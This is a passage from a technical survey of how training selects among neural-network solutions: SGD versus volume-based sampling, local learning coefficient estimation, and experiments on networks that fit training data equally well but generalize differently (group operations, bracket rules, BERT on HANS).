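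SGD and the Gaussian process no longer agreed when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. SGD's test error rose to 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD found the large-volume functions, but most of its runs ended at functions that sampling by volume would rarely produce. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training follows volume only when volumes differ enormously, and that the details of the optimizer have more influence when volumes are closer. Even with clean labels, for instance, changing the batch size changed the average test error of networks trained with Adam from 1.13% to 2.67%.

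SGD is far better than sampling by volume with 16 images, but the two are close with 10,000 clean images. This fits Pakman and colleagues' account, although the two experiments differ in many ways besides the amount of data.

### Solutions with equal test accuracy

All these studies measure accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution or on similar inputs. None measures how solutions divide in their predictions on off-distribution inputs, which can't be inferred from a large volume of accurate solutions.

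As in the earlier calculation, suppose two groups of networks are both 99% accurate on the training distribution but follow different rules elsewhere, and the first group has 100 times the volume of the second. Fitting n examples multiplies both volumes by 0.99ⁿ on average, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 however large n is. Similarly, in the two-feature classifier, more training inputs along the line through (3, 1) would constrain 3a + b further but leave the 98% and 2% shares almost unchanged.

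More data can separate the groups if their accuracies differ even slightly. With accuracies of 99.1% and 99%, 10,000 examples change the ratio by a factor of about 24,000. Rare examples on which the two rules disagree can therefore matter a great deal if the training distribution contains them. If it does not, the prior and the training method determine the proportions, which matters for the later arguments from volume to hidden misalignment.

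*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) shows that networks with equal test accuracy can respond differently to further training. It compares networks sampled from high-entropy regions with networks trained by AdamW, another variant of SGD, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds generalized well, but after both had memorized new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks had dropped to about 75%. This result doesn't show how their answers would compare on unfamiliar inputs.

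## Sampling around a single trained network

The radial search of Scherlis and Belrose measures how far one network's weights can move before its predictions change by a set amount. Researchers can also study this neighbourhood with SGLD. They start a chain at the trained weights, add a force that pulls it back towards them, and record how much the training loss rises. They use the rise to estimate the *local learning coefficient*, the rate at which the volume around a solution shrinks. The chain doesn't need to cross any barrier, so the long waits between basins don't matter, but the estimate describes only one neighbourhood.

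### Holding the chain near one network

Let θ* be the trained weights. Localized SGLD draws from a density proportional to

exp(−sL(θ) − (γ/2)·|θ − θ*|²), where s = n/T.

The first term favours low loss, as before. The second acts like a spring tied to the trained weights. Its pull grows in proportion to the distance, and γ sets its stiffness. In effect, it replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, which on its own would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√γ. Each step of the chain is

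θ ← θ − α[s·g + γ(θ − θ*)] + √(2α) · ξ,

where g is the gradient of the average loss on a random batch. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed the standard estimator, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, set out as follows:

1. Compute the loss at θ*.
2. Run the chain from θ* and discard the early steps.
3. Average the loss over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the loss at θ* and multiply by s.

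The estimate is therefore

λ̂ = s · (average loss along the chain − L(θ*)).

The theory behind the estimator uses a temperature T of about log n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, T is 13.8 and s is about 72,400, so a rise of 0.01 nats gives an estimate of 724.

### The volume law

The local learning coefficient λ is an exponent. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near θ* whose loss is within ε of the minimum there. As ε approaches zero,

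V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually less important.

For example, if a model has a single weight w and loss L = w², the weights within tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is one half. If the loss is L = w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is one quarter. Tightening the tolerance 10,000-fold shortens the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

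The estimator gives the same values. Without the spring, and with L = w^(2k), the density is proportional to exp(−sw^(2k)). Substituting w = s^(−1/(2k))·u shows that its integral Z is a constant times s^(−1/(2k)). The average loss is the derivative of −log Z with respect to s, which is 1/(2ks). Multiplying by s gives 1/(2k), which is one half for w² and one quarter for w⁴.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms in different weights, their contributions to λ add up. A minimum that is quadratic in d directions has λ = d/2, which matches the half unit of energy per direction found earlier. A direction in which the loss stays constant contributes nothing. A low λ therefore means the weights can move in many directions, or a long way, while the loss stays low.

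The spring reduces the estimate just as a narrow Gaussian prior reduces the excess loss. With s and γ in the earlier formula, a quadratic direction with curvature h contributes ½ · sh/(sh + γ) instead of ½. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model followed a log-linear relationship with γ when only the sampler's settings changed. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret without its γ, T and step size.

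The logarithmic factor appears when low-loss regions cross. For example, the loss L = u²v² is zero along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is within a tolerance ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2. Estimates of λ approach ½ very slowly in this case. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that even an exact sampler would give 0.43 at s = 10,000 with a weak spring.

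### Singular learning theory

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different predictions. Under this assumption, every minimum has λ = d/2, and with enough data the posterior becomes a Gaussian around the best weights. Neural networks violate the assumption because some changes to their weights leave the outputs unchanged. Mathematicians call a minimum where this happens *degenerate*.

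In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, describes a model with ten weights. If the loss near one minimum is a sum of ten squares, λ is 5. If it is a sum of only eight squares, moving the weights in the other two directions does not change the loss, and λ is 4.

At T = 1, the theory says that the posterior probability of a neighbourhood is roughly proportional to

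exp(−nL(θ*)) · n^(−λ).

Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 nats higher than solution B but a coefficient lower by 10. With 50,000 examples, B gains a factor of e^50 from its lower loss, but A gains e^108 from its lower coefficient, so the posterior favours A. With a million examples, the factors are e^1,000 for B and e^138 for A, so the posterior favours B. The theory therefore predicts that the posterior can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates. Murfet says researchers do not know whether this prediction is relevant to training very large models.

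### What the coefficient leaves out

The coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, so it cannot give the volume at a particular tolerance. For example, L = 10⁶w⁴ has a lower coefficient than L = w², but at a tolerance of 0.01 its interval has length 0.02, against 0.2 for L = w². Its interval is the longer one only at tolerances below 10⁻⁶. Scherlis and Belrose measure volume at one stated tolerance, so the two methods can rank a pair of networks differently.

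A chain held near one network also provides no information about solutions in other basins. Even nearby, the estimator uses only each sample's loss, not its predictions. Moving along the line 3a + b = 5 in the two-feature classifier changes the function, while rescaling a hidden unit in the |x| network does not, but both kinds of freedom contribute zero to λ. Researchers would have to save the sampled weights and run them on off-distribution inputs to find out whether nearby solutions behave alike there.

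### A benchmark with known answers

No one can compute the exact coefficient of an ordinary neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived a formula in 2024. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. Such a network computes the same functions as a single matrix, but its minima are degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product.

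Existing theory does not guarantee that SGLD works even here. For L = w⁴, the gradient part of a step subtracts 4αsw³ from w. Once w² exceeds 1/(2αs), this moves w past zero to a point further from zero than where it started, and the next step is larger still. Deep linear networks also have gradients that grow faster than linearly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence proofs do not cover these networks.

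They compared five samplers: SGLD, SGHMC, a related method with adaptive friction, and two versions of SGLD that adjust each weight's step size, one modelled on the optimizer RMSProp and one on Adam. They generated random networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, with up to 40 layers in the largest class. For each class, they ran each sampler on 100 problems, using a million examples, batches of 500 and 50,000 steps, and discarded the first 90% of the steps.

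Each sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs, and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by coefficient. Their advantage was clear for networks with at least a million weights, but less clear in the smallest class.

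Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually. The RMSProp version also gave more consistent estimates on a small language model, although the correct values are unknown. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a similar preconditioned sampler for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the training loss.

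The benchmark shows that local sampling can work on linear networks with 100 million weights, but every chain started at weights that exactly produce the target function. Trained networks seldom reach an exact minimum, and their degeneracies may differ from those of linear networks.

### Fine features of the training data

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) ask which features of the data affect the estimate. They represent text as a table of the probability of each continuation given each context, and use singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns called modes, each with a strength. In the simplest case, a context x is always followed by a continuation y, and y follows only x. This mode's strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability 1 in 10,000 has strength 0.01 and one with probability 1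 in a million has strength 0.001. In a large collection of web text and other documents, one strong mode links phrases such as "in response" and "in order" to the next word, "to".

Removing the weak modes gives a simplified data distribution. Chen and Murfet prove that the estimate barely changes under this simplification if two conditions hold wherever the chains go. The loss gradients under the full and simplified data must differ by less than a small number A, and the losses by less than B. The proof compares two chains that receive the same random noise, one for each distribution. The difference in gradients pushes the chains apart and the spring pulls them together. With a constant step size, the estimates then differ by at most about

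sQA/(γ/s − M) + 2sB,

where Q is the steepest slope of the loss and M bounds its curvature. The result holds with high probability if the dataset and batches are large enough. It also requires small steps and a spring stiff enough that γ exceeds sM.

Both terms grow with s, so at a high temperature the estimate reflects only the strong patterns, and lowering the temperature lets weaker ones contribute. Two networks that differ only in how they handle a rare pattern in the training data could therefore have nearly the same estimate, even if that pattern distinguishes two rules that disagree on other inputs.

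The stiffness condition is hard to meet. Chen and Murfet report using s = 10 and γ = 300 for a language model with 6.9 billion weights, so the condition requires M to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but an earlier study had estimated a maximum of 150 for a ResNet with only 270,000 weights. The condition also means that the spring is stiffer than the loss in every direction. Each direction then contributes less than one quarter to the estimate instead of one half, by the formula for quadratic directions, so the theorem applies where the estimate is well below λ.

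The definition of λ assumes that the weights are at a minimum, but estimates often look sensible for language models that have not reached one. As a partial explanation, Chen and Murfet suggest that the trained weights may be close to a minimum for the simplified data, which contains only the patterns the model has learned.

### Noise in the loss measurements

If θ* is not a minimum, the chain can reach weights with lower loss and the estimate becomes negative. Cai starts from an alternative that multiplies the variance of the loss along the chain by s² and does not use the loss at θ*. This alternative also gives 1/(2k) for L = w^(2k).

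The alternative is very sensitive to batch noise. In one of Cai's tests, s was 10,000 and each loss measurement had random error with a standard deviation of 0.002. Even after averaging 64 measurements at each step, the error added 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.55. Cai's correction estimates this contribution from the spread among repeated measurements at the same weights, then subtracts it. This reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58.

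Cai then applied the methods to five small networks during training on MNIST:

| Epoch | Standard estimate | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Measurement noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected figure at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected figure fell in all five networks while the corrected one rose, so the noise had hidden the increase.

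The correction removes errors in measuring the loss but not errors in where the chain goes, so it does not make the result a local learning coefficient. On a slope with constant gradient g, the standard estimate is −s²|g|²/γ and the variance estimate is +s²|g|²/γ, although there is no minimum to describe. The late rise in the MNIST networks disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss changes, so it may reflect slope instead of degeneracy.

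### Chains that leave the neighbourhood

The most serious doubts concern large language models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the task of closing nested brackets. They applied SGLD to the whole model and to each of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, at 154 points during training.

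The spring was far too weak to keep the chains local. For a single attention head, each step added noise with variance 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to every weight, which over 160 steps gives a standard deviation of √(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.063. Across all components, the expected movement was typically 2.6 times the size of an average weight. In a direct test, none of 48 chains ended where the model's predictions were still nearly the same as at the start.

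For the whole model at the end of training, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56. Guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83. Without the loss gradient, the noise and the spring alone gave an average of 11.59, so the gradient had only a modest effect.

This explains why the response of the whole model tracked its ordinary loss. If the noise destroys the model's predictions at every stage of training, the loss after adding noise is always about the same, and the estimate is roughly s times the difference between a constant and the original loss. Across the 154 training stages, the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the original loss. This relationship does not explain the responses of single components, which tracked how well the network represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.61 after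 adjusting for training stage and original loss. Adjusting for weight size as well reduced the correlation to 0.46, so part of the signal came from how large the noise was relative to the weights.

Changing the settings did not solve the problem. With s between 636 and 1,700 and γ = 100, which Ji and colleagues describe as standard, the chains still left the neighbourhood. They also lowered the loss on the small test batch, as further training would, so nearly all the estimates were negative. With γ = 10⁶ every chain stayed close, but the samples then reflected little except the spring, which overwhelmed the loss.

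These results do not contradict the benchmark, whose chains started from an exact minimum, used a value of s more than 40 times higher, and ran for about 300 times as many steps. The contrast suggests that a sampler that works at 100 million weights can fail on a larger model with short chains and little data. Plotting the loss and the size of the weight changes along the chain would reveal this kind of failure.

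Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only small perturbations that preserved the predictions. Within that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so the estimate was close to a count of the steep directions. But the count kept growing as s/γ rose. From 10⁴ to 10⁶, each tenfold increase typically multiplied it by about four, and the next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The model has directions of every steepness, with no gap between steep and flat, so its estimated local learning coefficient varies with the settings instead of having a single value.

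At the end of training, the local estimates correlated with the effect of deleting each component. The rank correlation was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### The pull towards degenerate solutions

A chain can also move to a different kind of solution while staying at low loss. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time process that SGLD approximates, as the temperature approaches zero. The process then stays on the set of weights with zero loss. Larsson divides this set into parts according to their local learning coefficient and derives how the process should move within each part.

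The loss L = x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, it rises as y² from the horizontal axis, where λ is one half, and as x⁴ from the vertical axis, where λ is one quarter. At horizontal distance x from the origin, a loss tolerance of ε allows y a range of ±√ε/x², so halving x makes the range four times as wide. Random motion therefore carries the process towards the origin, with a drift of −2/x that grows without limit as x shrinks. Once the process reaches the origin, it moves onto the vertical axis and stays there.

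This matters because the estimator's definition requires that no equally good weights in the neighbourhood have a lower coefficient than θ*. A chain that starts on the horizontal axis and drifts to the vertical one would give an estimate near one quarter for a network whose true coefficient is one half. The drift happens because the low-temperature posterior concentrates on the more degenerate solutions, so it is not a sampling error. A chain can therefore visit some solutions far more often than others even when no barrier separates them.

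Larsson proves that the mathematical form describing the process converges to the predicted one, but not that the process itself converges. The proof requires the loss to be real-analytic, which it generally isn't for ReLU networks, and the noise to be equally strong in every direction, which it isn't in ordinary SGD.

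## Training data that two rules explain equally well

Some researchers build a training set that two known rules explain equally well, train many networks on it, and then test them on inputs for which the rules give different answers. These tests show which rule each network follows on unfamiliar inputs, something the local learning coefficient does not show directly. The two-feature classifier, with its test input (3, −1), was a small example of this method.

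The experiments below all repeat the training, so their counts are not shares of weight space.

### Two groups that share half a table

In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. Two groups can have the same elements but different operations. For example, suppose each element is a pair (h, k), where h is 0, 1 or 2 and k is 0 or 1. The first operation adds the two h's, wrapping round after 2, and the two k's, wrapping round after 1. The second does the same, except that it subtracts the second h from the first when the first k is 1.

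The operations agree on the 18 pairs in which the first k is 0, and on 6 more in which the second h is 0. They disagree on the other 12. For instance, combining (1, 1) with (1, 0) gives (2, 1) under the first operation and (0, 1) under the second. The 24 pairs on which the operations agree don't determine which answer is right.

In 2025, researchers trained networks on two larger groups built in the same way. S5 consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A5 × Z2 combines the 60 reorderings that take an even number of swaps with an independent on-off switch. The two operations agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs (55%), and the researchers trained on all of these. No other pairs fit both rules, so more data of the same kind could not have distinguished the two rules.

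Each network had one hidden layer and trained on the whole training set at every step, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. Networks trained on tasks like this often *grok*, meaning that they fit the training pairs early and begin to answer other pairs correctly much later. Of 100 networks, about 4 learned the whole S5 table and about 6 learned the whole A5 × Z2 table. The other 90 or so answered every training pair correctly but followed neither operation on the remaining pairs.

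The researchers also trained 10,000 networks on data that fit both groups in a smaller pair, S4 and A4 × Z2. Of these networks, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4 × Z2, and 93% learned neither. The networks that learned neither computed many different functions, most of which were not simple mixtures of the two group operations.

The researchers suspected that networks prefer the simpler group, but could not find a measure of complexity that predicted the outcome. In one pair, the only group any network learned was the one where the order of the elements makes no difference, which fits the idea. In another pair, no network learned either group, possibly because some answers appeared more often than others in that training set.

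### Whether the local learning coefficient told the rules apart

At the end of training, the researchers recorded the training loss, overall weight size, and local learning coefficient of each of the 10,000 networks. They estimated the coefficient with a noisy chain held near the trained weights. Networks that learned S4 tended to have the lowest values on all three measures. Those that learned A4 × Z2 had higher losses and coefficients, but these were still below what was typical for networks that learned neither.

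However, a low coefficient was not a reliable sign that a network had learned either group, because many networks that had learned neither also had low coefficients and low losses. These networks may have found other simple solutions, possibly ones that don't correspond to any group.

A second problem was that the final training loss and the estimated coefficient were highly positively correlated across the networks. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it, though they suspected a quirk of small networks trained on groups. Within a single training run, the loss usually falls while the coefficient rises, because the network is learning more detailed patterns. The failure seen in the billion-weight language model, where the noise destroyed the network's predictions, is an unlikely explanation because it makes the estimate fall as the original loss rises.

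Because of this correlation, the experiment cannot show that the coefficient contains information about the rule beyond what the training loss gives. It also cannot explain why S4 was 13 times as common. In singular learning theory, a lower loss and a lower coefficient each raise a solution's posterior probability, and the S4 networks had both. Training also does not necessarily follow the posterior.

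In runs on the larger groups, the coefficient dropped sharply as a network began to answer the held-out pairs correctly. But it also dropped in some runs that never learned either group.

Late in training, networks that had learned either group stopped changing their answers, while those that had learned neither often kept changing theirs on held-out pairs. Every network's answers on the training pairs were fixed by then, so the training loss and accuracy gave little sign of these changes.

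Even a network that already follows one rule can drift away from it. The researchers first trained networks on random samples of the full S5 table, which reliably taught them S5, and then continued training them on only the shared pairs. About 7% of these networks partly lost S5 while still answering every shared pair correctly, and a few later recovered it. The figure was 8% for networks that started from A5 × Z2.

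### Counting brackets or nesting them

A bracket task gives a more even division between two rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, trained networks to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, another term for off-distribution.) Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting:** accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
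- **Nesting:** accept it if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires them to nest correctly. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. For example, "(())" satisfies both and "(()" satisfies neither. The off-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but in the wrong order. A network that only counts parentheses accepts all of these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

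In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers. Each had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. They trained every combination of these settings from five sets of initial weights, with three data orders for each. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

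They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, and none learned to count, so all were closer to the nesting rule. The LSTMs had about 250,000 weights and the transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the network's design from the effect of its size.

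Sixty-six of the transformers (24%) accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight (10%) rejected at least nine tenths of the strings, but only three of these rejected them all. Li and colleagues regard the clusters in the results as evidence that networks either follow a rule or do not, but many of their networks fell in between. By a looser standard, 53% of the runs settled near one of the two rules, with a rejection rate below 20% or above 80%.

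On strings unlike the training data, eighteen networks followed a third rule that nobody had designed, accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of the ones they should reject. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through a stage of following the same rule during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the finished network suppresses it on ordinary strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

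Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned nesting, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks varied widely. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned to count. Without it, 18 of 30 used the first symbol instead. Weight decay also moved three-layer networks towards counting, but it moved two-layer networks towards nesting. So even if weight decay favours simple solutions, which rule is simpler depends on the network. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

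Initial weights and data order mattered about equally. Changing either one alone often moved the rejection rate by 10 percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme cases. In the earlier experiments on image classifiers, initial weights had the larger effect on predictions. Their relative importance may depend on the task, so varying only one of the two could miss a large share of the variation.

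Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network would follow without showing it any test strings. They looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had no such head.

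The heads did not necessarily cause the behaviour. When the researchers disabled the most common type of head, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely, so those heads had been interfering with it. An internal feature can therefore help sort solutions by behaviour even if it does not produce that behaviour.

### Runs that never settle, and data that settles them

Grammar has a similar ambiguity. To turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" For "The dog that can swim will chase the cat", only the second rule gives a grammatical question.

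*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that networks trained on examples that fit both rules reached similar training losses and similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, whatever their random seed. With some seeds, the network settled on one rule. With others, its accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules kept rising and falling during training. In these unstable runs, the rule a researcher observes depends on when training stops, so a single final test can be misleading.

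The variety of the training data can also affect which rule a network learns, even when both rules still fit. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) controlled how strongly a symbol's identity predicted its role in a pattern. When each symbol always had the same role, a network could either learn the pattern or memorize which symbols play which role. On a test that reversed the roles, networks trained with 100 symbols failed, while networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed. A larger vocabulary requires more memorization, which may make the pattern easier to learn by comparison.

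### One hundred copies of BERT

Earlier demonstrations of this kind of variation used synthetic tasks. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported it with an ordinary language dataset. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

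The 100 networks behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is often right in MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the accuracy of the 100 networks on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

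| Type of example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Joined nouns ("the athlete and the judge") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types together | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The best and worst networks differed in accuracy by 50 percentage points across the five types, so they must have disagreed on at least half of these examples. On MNLI, an average pair of networks disagreed on about 7% of examples.

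The networks' scores were widely spread rather than split into two groups, one using the shortcut and one using grammar. Even the best network was only slightly above chance overall, and nearly every network failed on passive sentences. So part of the weakness was common to all the solutions that fine-tuning reached, and the rest came from chance differences between runs.

### Basins and strategies

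Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether networks with different strategies also lie in different regions of weight space. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the straight line between each pair of the same 100 networks. The loss rose little between two networks that both did well on the shortcut examples, or between two that both did badly. It rose more between a network that did well and one that did badly.

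To sort all 100 networks, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure that was less sensitive to where in a basin each network sat. They used the *convexity gap*, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line between two networks. Suppose the loss along that line runs 0.50, 0.40, 0.55, 0.40, 0.50. The barrier measured from the ends is only 0.05, because each end sits on the side of a dip. Measured from the bottoms of the two dips, the barrier is 0.15, which is the convexity gap.

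Grouping the networks by this measure gave one cluster of 88 and one of 12. On the shortcut examples, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. But networks in the larger cluster tended to wrongly predict that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, for example, that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Because this mistake requires some grasp of grammar, Juneja and colleagues concluded that one basin contains networks that use sentence structure and the other networks that treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

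Grouping the networks by basin probably gives slightly different groups from grouping them by score, although *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two as essentially equivalent. All 12 networks in the smaller cluster scored below 16%, but scores in the larger cluster had a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its networks probably scored below 16% too.

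The basins also differed slightly in average accuracy on ordinary examples, with 84.4% in the larger and 83.9% in the smaller. Networks that did better on embedded clauses tended to do worse on ordinary examples, which counts against the idea that the smaller basin contains worse networks in general.

The sceptic has a better case on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The networks again formed two clusters that differed on a test with rearranged words, but the clusters differed even more clearly in their ordinary scores. On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, only one network out of 48 stood apart, which is too few to generalize from.

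Juneja and colleagues tested whether reordering the units could remove the ridges. The matching algorithm left every unit in place, which suggests that the clusters are not reordered copies of each other, although a better algorithm might find an order that this one missed. They also connected networks from the two clusters by a curved path of nearly constant loss, so the clusters are in separate basins only when connected by straight lines.

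Networks well inside one cluster seldom moved to the other during ordinary fine-tuning. On the question-matching task, networks near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster late in training, while networks near the centre of either cluster moved further in. The sharpness of a network's minimum predicted its strategy poorly.

The pattern disappeared for RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa did much better on the shortcut examples and formed no clear clusters, even though the barriers between these copies were about as high as those between the BERT networks. Juneja and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining may reduce the number of strategies that fine-tuning can produce. The clusters also largely vanished for BERT when the researchers trained the new classifier alone before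 training the whole network, so that every run of full training started from nearly the same weights.

Fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained image model can also generalize differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to judge whether two shapes are the same. Each setup had five runs, which differed only in the order of the data. In the two setups that generalized best, most runs did well on all three sets of unfamiliar shapes, but two of five in one setup and one of five in the other did much worse on all three. With so few runs, these proportions are very uncertain, and the experiment did not test whether the two kinds of network were in different basins.

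### How small a change is enough

A change even smaller than reordering the examples might send a run to another basin. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both with the same batches, the same image distortions and no randomness from the hardware, so any difference at the end came from the change to the weights.

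For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the two finished networks, as was changing all the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

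Wider and shallower networks, larger batches, and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even combined, they did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

Kwok and colleagues reordered the units to check that the two networks computed different functions. This did not lower the barriers, which they took as a sign of real differences. The evidence is weak, because reordering also leaves large barriers between separately trained ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width. Averaging the predictions of the original and changed networks gives better evidence. The average was more accurate when their internal representations differed more, which suggests that the networks made different mistakes.

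Unlike these experiments, the work on groups tested which rule a network follows. The researchers made small random changes to the weights at regular points during training, then continued training. Early on, a change could alter which group the network learned. The outcome became stable later, but well before the network's answers on held-out pairs showed which group it had learned. In one run, the network briefly moved towards A5 × Z2 and became more sensitive to small changes, then returned to S5.

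Fine-tuning a pretrained network is usually far more stable than training from random weights, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of their five language tasks, the copies with the most pretraining ended with the largest barriers. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent open language model, on mathematics problems. This makes the length of pretraining a less likely explanation for why RoBERTa formed no clusters. However, RoBERTa differed from BERT in other ways, and Kwok and colleagues measured barriers without testing strategies.

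### Why near-optimal solutions can still fail these tests

A theorem seems at first to contradict all these results. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that near-optimal models remain near-optimal when the data distribution changes slightly. Let D be the original distribution and D′ the new one. The theorem has three conditions:

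- The loss always lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does.
- The inputs may change in frequency, but the correct labels for a given input may not.
- The KL divergence from D to D′ is small: KL(D‖D′) ≤ ε²/8.

Then every model whose average loss is within ε/2 of the best possible under D is within ε of the best possible under D′.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation between the two distributions by √(KL/2), here at most ε/4. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, a model's average loss can change by at most the total variation. In the worst case, the model's loss rises by ε/4 and its best competitor's falls by ε/4, so the gap between them grows from ε/2 to ε.

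The condition is very strict. With a tolerance of two percentage points (ε = 0.02), the KL divergence can be at most 0.00005 nats and the total variation at most 0.005, which means at most half a percent of the probability can move from some inputs to others.

A test designed to separate two rules draws its inputs from a different distribution than the training data. In the bracket task, the test contains only strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which have zero probability under the training distribution. The total variation between the two distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite. The theorem allows the observed result, in which a network that counts brackets, judged by the nesting rule, has an error rate near 0% on the training distribution and 100% on the test.

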